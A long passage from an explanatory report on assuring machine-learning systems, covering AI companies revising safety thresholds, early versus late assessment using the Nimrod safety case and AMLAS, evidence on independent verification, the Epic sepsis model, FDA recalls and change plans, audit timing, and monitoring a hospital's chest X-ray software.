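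On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A self-serving motive is less likely because the company still had to admit this despite the July wording. But Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, and outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision.

### Telling learning from moving the bar

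Some revisions clearly tighten the rules. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and precautions before a model reaches the main thresholds, and the same update raised the security standard for misuse risks. Nobody needs to suspect a company of making its own rules stricter to get a model through. Other changes call for a closer look:

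| Sign | Suggests learning | Suggests moving the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of results | The people deciding had not seen them | The system had just failed or come close |
| Reason | A new fact about the danger or a fault in the test | Competitors, cost or a launch date |
| Scope | The change applies to every system, including ones it hurts | It removes the one requirement in the way |
| Approval | Someone with no stake in the result agreed | The team that needed a pass decided |
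| Record | The old wording and the old verdict stay public | The old version disappears |

No single sign is decisive. A company might look for faults in a test only because its model failed it, but any real fault it finds still needs fixing.

Anthropic's record-keeping is good by this standard. It publishes marked-up copies of each policy revision, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former goals with their original wording, target date and outcome. Its approval process is weaker. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The trust can insist on an outside review of a risk report, but the policy only requires the board to consult it about changes to the thresholds.

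An assessor who works with such a company could ask for a contract that applies a new definition only to models whose testing has not begun, unless the new definition is stricter. The contract could also require the company to state its verdict under both wordings whenever a threshold changes between two reports. In its August report, Anthropic would then have judged the pace of research by both the April and July definitions, so that readers could see whether the change affected the verdict.

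## Deciding when assessment should begin

The hospital's team learned halfway through its test that the vendor had not designed the software for the new scanner. The vendor had made that choice years earlier, when it decided which machines its training images would come from. An assessor involved then could have asked about other scanners before the vendor made its final selection.

The hospital is relying on post hoc assurance, which begins once a system is finished or already in use. Lifecycle assurance begins with the system's requirements and continues through design, release, changes and retirement. The choice between them matters most before release, when the developer can still change almost anything.

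### What a late assessor does well

An assessor who starts late tests the version that people will use. Developers often change the data, the model or even the requirements after a disappointing test, so an assessor who starts early and approves the training images in March may find in September that the vendor has replaced half of them. A hospital team that starts late has only one version and one alarm threshold to examine.

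Starting late also takes less work. An assessor who follows a product from the beginning must attend reviews for a year or more and read drafts that the vendor later abandons, and some of the products will never reach a hospital. A late assessor also comes to the design fresh. Engineers who have worked on a design for two years stop noticing its oddities, and an assessor who worked alongside them may too.

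Most buyers cannot begin assessment until a product is on sale. A vendor with 300 customers cannot admit 300 assessors to its design meetings, and a hospital has usually not heard of the product before then.

European law also allows a finished product to be assessed. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer vouches that its production is consistent. It can examine the individual unit that the manufacturer wants to sell. Or it can assess the manufacturer's quality management system, the only route concerned mainly with how the manufacturer works.

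### What the finished software no longer shows

An assessor can learn little from a finished product about why it was designed that way. Suppose the X-ray software raises an alarm at any score above 50. The vendor may have chosen that threshold after asking emergency doctors how many false alarms they would tolerate, or because 50 is a round number. The software behaves the same either way, but the hospital would want to know the reason before changing the threshold.

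Testing the finished product also can't reveal what data was discarded. Suppose the vendor collected 12,000 X-rays and threw out 1,500, probably the hardest ones, because its radiologists disagreed about them. The hospital's test might show that the software misses faint collapses, but not that the vendor had discarded examples that could have trained it to find them.

Training history matters because developers usually train many versions and keep the one that scores best. For example, a vendor might test 40 versions on the same 200 cases of collapsed lung, when every version has a true miss rate of 5%. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one version missed four or fewer, a miss rate of 2% or less. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the chosen version's score would still overstate its accuracy,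 and an assessor who sees only that version cannot tell by how much.

An assessor who starts late also loses the chance to have problems fixed quickly. If the software fails and the vendor retrains it, the hospital needs new cases, because the vendor now knows where the old test was hard. The hospital sees about 120 suitable patients with collapsed lungs a year, so collecting another 240 would take two years.

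Records can fill many of these gaps. If nobody kept any, the developer may offer to write the missing safety case afterwards, as happened with an ageing British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the deeper causes and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

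The danger had built up over 20 years. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's copy of the review's executive summary, identifies three design flaws: the hot-air duct fitted in about 1969, a second duct connected to it in about 1979, and the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling installed in about 1989.

Nobody wrote a safety case for the Nimrod until 2001, the year before regulations made one compulsory. BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that designed the aircraft, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

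The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft had spent about two-thirds of those years without the permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force had used it much more heavily since the late 1990s.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

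The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser, and it should have caught this. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Although QinetiQ was a separate company and so formally independent, it did not form its own view of the aircraft.

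The Nimrod's safety case was also written without consulting the people who knew the aircraft best. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. He described many safety cases for old equipment as archaeology, because their writers mostly dug up design documents from decades earlier.

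Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two academics at the University of York, that it is counter-productive to reverse-engineer the safety case that developers should have written at the time. They would look instead at how people operate the system now, identify the hazards and ask which controls are inadequate. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risks instead of assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement he made in December 2009, he said the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

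Haddon-Cave concluded that even in 2004, a careful safety case for the Nimrod would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the late start made it easy to assume that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades. A hospital that assesses its X-ray software after two years of apparently trouble-free use will be tempted to make the same assumption about it.

### Building the safety case during development

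Developers who write the safety case as they go can record their choices while they still remember the reasons. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for doing this with machine learning. The method has six stages that run in parallel with development, and the developer writes one part of the safety argument at the end of each. A developer who gets a bad result at any stage may have to return to an earlier one.

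During scoping, the developer describes the system, where people will use it and what the machine learning component must do to keep them safe. For a cancer-screening system, this includes the permitted types of X-ray machine and how closely an independent clinician will check the output. An assessor of the collapsed-lung software would compare the vendor's description with a real emergency department and check whether the description accounts for doctors who trust the software too much.

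**Safety requirements.** The developer turns these needs into measurable limits. For a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing, one limit might be that the box its software draws around each person is at most 10% too large in any dimension. Some limits must cover robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The assessor checks that the measures reflect how much harm each error could cause. For example, a simple accuracy score treats misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 the same as misreading it as 30, although the first error is more dangerous.

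**Data.** The developer specifies what data it needs before collecting any, under four headings:

- *Relevance* means that the data resembles what the system will meet in use. One of the guidance's examples requires images representative of the X-ray machines in UK hospitals. If the vendor had written down such a requirement, the hospital could have spotted the problem with its new scanner before testing.
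- *Completeness* means covering the full range of conditions, such as patients standing up and lying down.
- *Accuracy* includes the quality of the labels. In one study of eye disease that the guidance cites, a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.
- *Balance* concerns the proportions of different groups. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure on data that came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too.

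The developer then assembles three separate data sets, one for building the model, one for testing it during development and one for the final verification. It also keeps a log of where the data came from. An assessor can read the log, relabel a sample of images and confirm that no patient appears in more than one set.

During model learning, the developer creates the model and tests it on the second set. An assessor should ask which designs the team tried, why it chose the one it did, and how many versions it compared.

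During verification, the developer tests the chosen model against each safety requirement, using the third set of images. Nobody used those images to choose among the 40 versions, so any luck the chosen model had on the second set doesn't inflate its results. The assessor can repeat these tests and add others.

During deployment, the developer connects the model to the rest of the system and tests them together. In the hospital, an assessor might discover at this point that images from the portable X-ray machine never reach the software.

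AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. Developers also set out the argument in diagrams. Haddon-Cave, who has seen diagrams yards long, warns that the notation can lead people to argue backwards from the claim at the top, which is that the system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped design AMLAS, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

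The method suits software with one job, such as finding collapsed lungs, but is harder to apply to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, so the companies that build products on it must define the setting and analyse the hazards. An assessor working early with the developer can examine the model's data and training, but only a company that turns the model into a specific product, such as a medical adviser, can work out which patients it might harm.

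### Does early checking work?

The best evidence on early assessment comes from independent verification and validation of conventional software. In this practice, a separate team checks the requirements, design and code, sometimes as developers produce them.

In a NASA-funded study at Virginia Tech, two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had an independent checking team. The researchers recorded the faults that each group found and removed in every phase. *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) reports that the group with the checkers found its errors earlier and took substantially less time, on average, to remove them. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that this group's finished software was also substantially more robust in a test of correct operation. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues later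 described the research in a computing magazine article, *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (1999).

The experiment supports early checking, but it had only one group of each kind. If the group with the checkers happened to have better programmers, the results would have looked much the same. The researchers' statistical analysis cannot rule this out, because counting more faults from the same group doesn't show how other groups would perform. The checkers were also an additional team, and the other group might have caught up if it had spent the same extra effort checking its own work.

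In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) classified 695 errors that an independent team found in the software that updated the Space Shuttle's flight data on launch day. The team received requirements and design documents for five of the software's nine components as the developers wrote them, but some or all of those documents were missing for the other four.

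| Phase in which the team found the error | Five components with early documents | Four components without a full set |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 50 (29%) | 57 (11%) |
| Design | 99 (58%) | 76 (14%) |
| Coding | 21 (12%) | 374 (71%) |
| Integration and system testing | 0 | 18 (3%) |

The team found 88% of the errors before coding in the first group of components and only 25% in the second. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a team can't find errors in documents it doesn't have. The figures show that there were plenty of errors to find early, but not how serious they were or how much money the team saved. Neal and colleagues had no cost data, so they relied on older studies for the savings. One of the authors worked for Intermetrics, the company that did the checking.

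NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got a less encouraging result when it used independent checking on two medium-sized flight dynamics software projects and compared them with two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the checking neither helped the process nor improved the product. With two projects on each side, ordinary differences between teams could easily hide a moderate benefit. But the Virginia Tech experiment was even smaller, so it would be inconsistent to accept its result and dismiss this one because of its size.

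Accidents provide indirect evidence for starting assessment early. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An assessor should therefore spend plenty of time on the requirements, which is easier before the developer has built anything. But a late assessor can question requirements too, and the thorough checking of aircraft software may be why it causes so few accidents.

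Together, these studies make it plausible that early checking finds errors sooner. They are too small or indirect to show how much safer early checking makes the final product, and none of them involved machine learning.

### Are late fixes always expensive?

Advocates of early assessment often say that errors become far more expensive to fix over time. Geary puts the increase at 100 times, which is typical. Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* shows a rise of the same size for large projects.

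In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the claim that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One paper listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others used fictitious examples.

The researchers then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time to the minute. The table gives the median time, in minutes, to find, fix and check an error:

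| Where the error arose | Found in a review of that work | Found in unit testing | Found in integration testing | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the increases in the study came close to a hundredfold, and only one was statistically significant. Errors from the planning phase took 24 minutes when developers found them in unit testing (tests of individual parts of the program), compared with 8 minutes in a review of the requirements. Requirements errors also seem to take longer in the later tests, and the slowest tenth of those found in system testing took more than two hours each, but their times varied so much that these increases could be due to chance.

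This is good evidence against a universal rule, but it does not show that late fixes are always cheap. The typical project lasted two months and had six people. All used the same development method, which includes frequent reviews and comes from the institute where two of the authors worked. The data stops at delivery and does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Menzies and colleagues also mention reports from Toshiba and IBM that, on large projects, an error cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though nobody has published the underlying data.

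With machine learning, the amount of work in a late fix depends on what the developer has to redo. Moving the alarm threshold takes a minute, and retraining on existing images might take a weekend. But if the vendor forgot to include patients who are lying down, it must find hundreds of them with both an X-ray and a CT scan, label the images, retrain the model and verify it again. It would have needed those images anyway, so starting assessment late mainly adds repeated work and delay.

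The stronger argument for starting assessment early is that some information is lost over time. A vendor can pay to retrain a model, but it may be unable to recover images it deleted or the reasoning of an engineer who has left.

### When advice becomes design

If an assessor starts early, the developer will soon ask what the assessor would accept. After a year of answers, the design is partly the assessor's own, and rejecting the system would mean admitting that some of those answers were bad advice.

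Froome would let an assessor give general advice but not specific advice. The assessor may explain how people usually structure a safety argument, since that helps any project and leaves the decision to the developer. If part of the safety case is weak, the assessor can point to a published standard or a similar project that handles that part better.

The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) allows assessors to advise on good safety management, the meaning of a standard or the consequences of particular technology choices. They may compromise their independence if they specify a design, a technology or a way to deal with a particular hazard. With the X-ray software, an assessor could explain that labels based on X-rays alone will hide some misses, but should not tell the vendor to lower its alarm threshold to 40.

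The distinction is less clear in practice. If the vendor is considering two designs and the assessor explains why one would never pass, the vendor knows which to choose. The assessor should therefore keep a written log of all advice, so that others can see how much it influenced the design.

A better remedy is to have one team advise the developer and another assess the system, with no shared staff or managers. British defence contracts sometimes require this. In a tender for an air surveillance system, the MOD asked for a safety auditor independent of the project team, its suppliers and the contractors who gave the team technical support on safety. The contract should also state each team's job, since QinetiQ never established its role on the Nimrod.

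Two teams cost more than one, and AI assessors are scarce. A cheaper option, similar to rotating auditors, is to have one assessor follow the development and a newcomer give the final verdict. The newcomer gets the first assessor's full records but has no earlier advice of their own to defend.

### What the hospital can still ask of the vendor

The hospital's contract already entitles its team to the labelling instructions, the list of excluded images and interviews with the engineers. AMLAS suggests several more requests:

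- the vendor's original description of the intended use, and the hazards it considered
- the reasons for the alarm threshold and for each performance target
- a breakdown of the training images by type of scanner, hospital, and patients' position, age and sex
- the number of versions the vendor trained, and how often it tested them on the images behind its published results
- what the software assumes about a hospital's image archive, and any problems when other hospitals installed it.

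The team should ask for these documents as the engineers wrote them, with the original dates. If a record does not exist, the vendor should say so. An explanation written afterwards for the hospital would be the kind of archaeology that Haddon-Cave criticised. If the records leave a gap, such as how many training images showed patients lying down, the team can concentrate its own testing there.

The hospital can still assess its own part of the work. The software's first test was inconclusive, and the team will need new patients if it wants to test the narrower claim about the older scanners. Meanwhile, the hospital can decide how doctors will see the alarms and what they should do if the software stops working at night. The assessors can review those plans before anyone puts them into practice. They should ask the radiographers and night-shift doctors who will use the system what could go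 wrong. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss were in a similar position, and nobody consulted them.

A single hospital has little influence over the vendor's next version, but several hospitals that buy together could ask the vendor to involve one shared assessor at the start, before the vendor decides which scanners to include.

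## Keeping the assessment valid after release

Suppose the hospital and two neighbouring hospitals pool their new patients for the test, and the software meets every limit on X-rays from the older type of scanner. All three hospitals start using it with those scanners only. The verdict covers one version of the software, the kinds of patients who came in during the test, and doctors who still read every X-ray themselves. Any of these could change within a year.

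After release, the vendor may update the software or move the alarm threshold. Even if nobody touches the software, it can become unsafe when its patients or users change. The hospital may open a trauma unit, which brings in more patients on stretchers, or a night-shift doctor may get into the habit of sending patients home when the software raises no flag, without waiting for the radiologist.

AI companies change their systems faster than hospitals do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

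### A sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, the health records company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospitals. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis,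 even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Most of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened, when a warning is of little use. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

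The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not check whether the alerts were accurate. Many of the extra ones may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker, but staff still had to deal with them during an emergency.

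Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It performed better than the old version at all four. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

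| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

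By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Publishing a bad result evidently does not get a product switched off, so somebody at each hospital has to be responsible for acting on the result.

### What recalls can and cannot reveal

Recalls show how often a fault becomes serious enough for a manufacturer to act. In the United States, a recall may be a repair or a software fix and doesn't necessarily take the product off the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving only 60 of the devices. About 43% of the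 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that went through the same main route to market, which does not require tests on patients.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. The researchers suggest that regulators could require tests on new patients, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

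The study relied on published summaries, so it would count a device as unvalidated if the company had validated it but not reported doing so. It also missed software fixes that nobody labelled as recalls, and it had little time to follow the newest devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43:

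| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. They estimated that a typical device would have a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate more than four times that of software alone, so some recalls may have had little to do with the AI. Together, the two studies make it plausible that missing evidence is linked to recalls, but they don't show that more testing would have prevented them.

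Ren and colleagues also looked at reports of problems with the devices. Among recalled devices, the most common type of problem concerned how people used them, including cases where people did not use the software as the manufacturer expected. Testing the software alone would not find such problems.

A low number of recalls is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can recall the device. If the X-ray software misses a small collapse and the radiologist finds it, the doctors will probably just treat the patient, and nobody will report a fault unless someone is counting the misses.

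### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Requiring a new assessment after every update would give developers a reason to leave known faults alone. The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

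The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. To be useful as a safeguard, it must also fix the result that each new version has to achieve. The vendor of the X-ray software might write a plan like this to cover the newer scanner:

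| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| What may change | The vendor may retrain the model on images from the newer scanner. The purpose and the types of patient stay the same. |
| How the vendor will test it | On 240 collapsed lungs and 300 healthy chests, X-rayed on the newer scanner at three or more hospitals, with CT scans as the reference and no images from the training data |
| Required result | At most six misses and 21 false alarms, and the same limits met again on the older scanners |
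| Possible harm and response | The new version may do worse for some patients, so every hospital can return to the old one within a day. |

A version that cleared X-rays without a radiologist would fall outside this plan, and the vendor would have to apply again.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, a change is not substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. The act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. These duties will not apply to the X-ray software until August 2028. Elsewhere, more regulators may adopt such plans, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*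 reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for the plans.

Like pre-registration, both rules set the criteria for future versions before those versions exist. A regulator or notified body can reject a pass mark that is too lenient.

The plan should require every version to meet the original limit on the miss rate. If each version may instead miss up to one percentage point more than the version before it, software that starts with a 2% miss rate could reach 7% after five updates, each of which passed. The plan should also require the developer to record failed attempts, because a developer that retrains and retests until a version passes is choosing the best of several trials.

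Developers still make many decisions on their own. They judge whether a change falls within the plan. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for this, which the developer follows. The developer also picks the test hospitals, has the images labelled and calculates the result. Epic's experience shows why outsiders should check some of this work. Its figures held up for the second version but not the first, and hospitals could not have told from the figures alone which to trust.

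Change plans suit narrow products best. An update to a chatbot can alter thousands of behaviours at once, so a developer would struggle to list the changes, let alone set a required result for each. Regulators have not settled how to handle this. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on topics including how to monitor them after release.

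### When outsiders should look again

A change plan covers the changes a developer intends to make. It would not have helped during the pandemic, when the sepsis model stayed the same but the patients changed. Outside assessors therefore need to return, and Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to time their visits to AI companies. Most of the costs of these options, and the kinds of problems they can miss, apply to other systems too.

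| Timing | Main advantage | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, by agreement | Easy to arrange, and good for trying out a method | A new contract for every further visit | Everything that changes afterwards; developers may also invite assessors only when they expect good news |
| Periodic | Results that assessors can compare over time | Regular staff time on both sides | Problems between visits, and anything the developer tidies up beforehand |
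| Triggered by events | Puts scarce assessors where the risk has changed | Arguments over what counts as a trigger | Events that the developer doesn't report, and slow changes that never trip a trigger |
| Unannounced | Shows ordinary working conditions | Disruption, and security checks at short notice | Problems between visits |
| Continuous | Assessors see changes as they happen and can check that fixes last | Permanent staff, desks and supervision | Faults that familiar assessors no longer notice or want to report |

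The right interval between reviews depends on how much harm can build up in that time. Suppose a fault makes the software miss an extra 10% of collapsed lungs at a hospital that sees 200 a year. If the fault appears at a random moment, it will last six months on average before a yearly review and cause about ten extra misses. With quarterly reviews, the average is two or three. Both figures hold only if the review finds the fault, which is far from certain with so few cases.

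Inspectors in several fields already make unannounced visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material, and British food hygiene officers use them to check restaurants. Surprise is most useful for finding problems that people could easily hide if warned, such as a dirty kitchen, and less useful for faults that nobody could hide in a week. AI companies may need notice to vet visitors and prepare secure laptops, so a realistic version of this for AI would set a period of a few months and let the assessor choose the date within it.

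Some regulators keep inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at national banks with assets above $500 billion. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector.

These precedents only partly support continuous assessment of AI companies. The inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR and the other evaluators at AI companies are there by agreement. A slaughterhouse inspector also does much the same job every day, while an evaluator at an AI company has to keep learning new systems.

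A permanent presence also makes familiarity more likely, because a resident assessor works in the same place every day. Besides rotation, Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who do not work at the company periodically review the resident team's findings. This is cheaper than replacing the team, but the reviewers can only question what the residents chose to write down.

Charnock and colleagues still think the leading AI companies change fast enough to justify continuous assessment now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They regard periodic visits, with extra ones after major events, as a stopgap. Their argument about speed is convincing, since a company can change its monitoring the day after an assessor leaves. But there are too few assessors to keep a team permanently at every company, and a team of two could spend its time on one system while another goes wrong.

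Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic assessments with automatic checks so that the same number of assessors can cover more companies. Assessors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, in depth at regular intervals, and would return after major releases and serious incidents. Automatic checks would track whatever changes daily, such as the model's behaviour and settings. This seems the better plan for most companies, with permanent teams only for the few whose internal systems could cause a catastrophe between visits.

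### Monitoring the X-ray software

The three hospitals can use the same mixture on a small scale. Their shared team cannot check every X-ray against a CT scan, but it can track a few numbers that would reveal a broken assumption. Locherer and colleagues call these safety performance indicators. In their example, if a system that detects people missed someone in five successive video frames, that would show that a claim in its safety case no longer holds, and engineers would look for the cause.

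The simplest indicator for the X-ray software is how often it raises a flag, because counting flags requires no diagnosis. Suppose it normally flags 80 of every 1,000 X-rays, and one hospital takes 1,000 a month on its older scanners. If nothing has changed, the monthly count will almost always fall between 55 and 105. A count outside that range means something has probably changed, such as the patients or the settings of an X-ray machine. The number of sepsis alerts would have gone outside a similar range within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases.

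The team also needs to count misses, but the software can bias that count. In the 2026 sepsis study, the researchers warned that an alert may prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which were part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could look more accurate than it was. Similarly, a flag may prompt a doctor to order a CT scan. Patients whose collapsed lungs the software missed would be less likely to get a scan, and the team would not count the collapses that went undetected. To reduce this bias, the team should search the records of patients with unflagged X-rays for any collapsed lung that doctors found within the next three days, by any method.

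| What the team watches | How often | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 X-rays | Monthly, automatically | Fewer than 55 or more than 105 |
| Misses among CT-confirmed collapses at all three hospitals | Every 20 cases, or about every two months | Three or more |
| Collapses found within three days of an unflagged X-ray | Monthly | Any case that caused serious harm |
| Time radiologists spend on unflagged X-rays | Quarterly, from the archive's logs | A fall of more than a fifth since before release |
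| Changes to the software, scanners, patients or use | As they happen | Any change that the original test did not cover |

The hospital's most important assumption was that radiologists would stay as careful as before. Tracking how long they spend on unflagged X-rays is an easy way to notice that this assumption may have failed, although a radiologist who spends less time may just have become quicker.

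Three misses in 20 is a deliberately blunt rule. The table shows how often it would stop the software, depending on the true miss rate:

| True miss rate | Chance of a stop after 20 cases | Chance of at least one stop in a year (120 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 5% | 8% | 38% |
| 12% | 44% | 97% |

Bad software will probably trigger the rule within a few months, and good software rarely will. One hospital would see only about 40 suitable cases a year on its older scanners and would take three times as long to notice bad software, which is a strong reason to pool results across hospitals.

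The contract should require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of any update, even one that a regulator approved in advance, and to let the hospitals keep the old version in the meantime. The team then runs the new version on a stored set of X-rays with CT diagnoses, and the new version must meet the original limits. The vendor learns only whether the new version passed. The team should replace part of the set every year. Any change to the limits goes through the same amendment procedure as before release.

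The hospitals should agree in advance on when to stop:

- **Pause.** The clinical safety officer on duty switches the flags off the same day after three misses in a batch of 20, or after serious harm that the software may have contributed to. An unusual number of flags also leads to a pause if nobody can explain it within two working days. The vendor's consent is not necessary.
- **Restart.** The software comes back only after the team has found the cause, tested the remedy and given a positive written opinion.
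- **Withdrawal.** The hospitals stop using the software for good if the cause is still unresolved after 90 days, if a new test shows that it exceeds a limit, or if the vendor refuses the records that the team needs.
- **Expiry.** The approval lapses after 12 months unless the team renews it. Before the first renewal, the visiting radiologist, who does not work with the local staff every day, checks a sample of the team's findings.

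A system gets harder to switch off the longer people rely on it. The sepsis researchers would have liked to run both versions silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. To avoid that position, the three hospitals could switch the X-ray software off for one announced day every six months and ask the night shift afterwards what they had missed.
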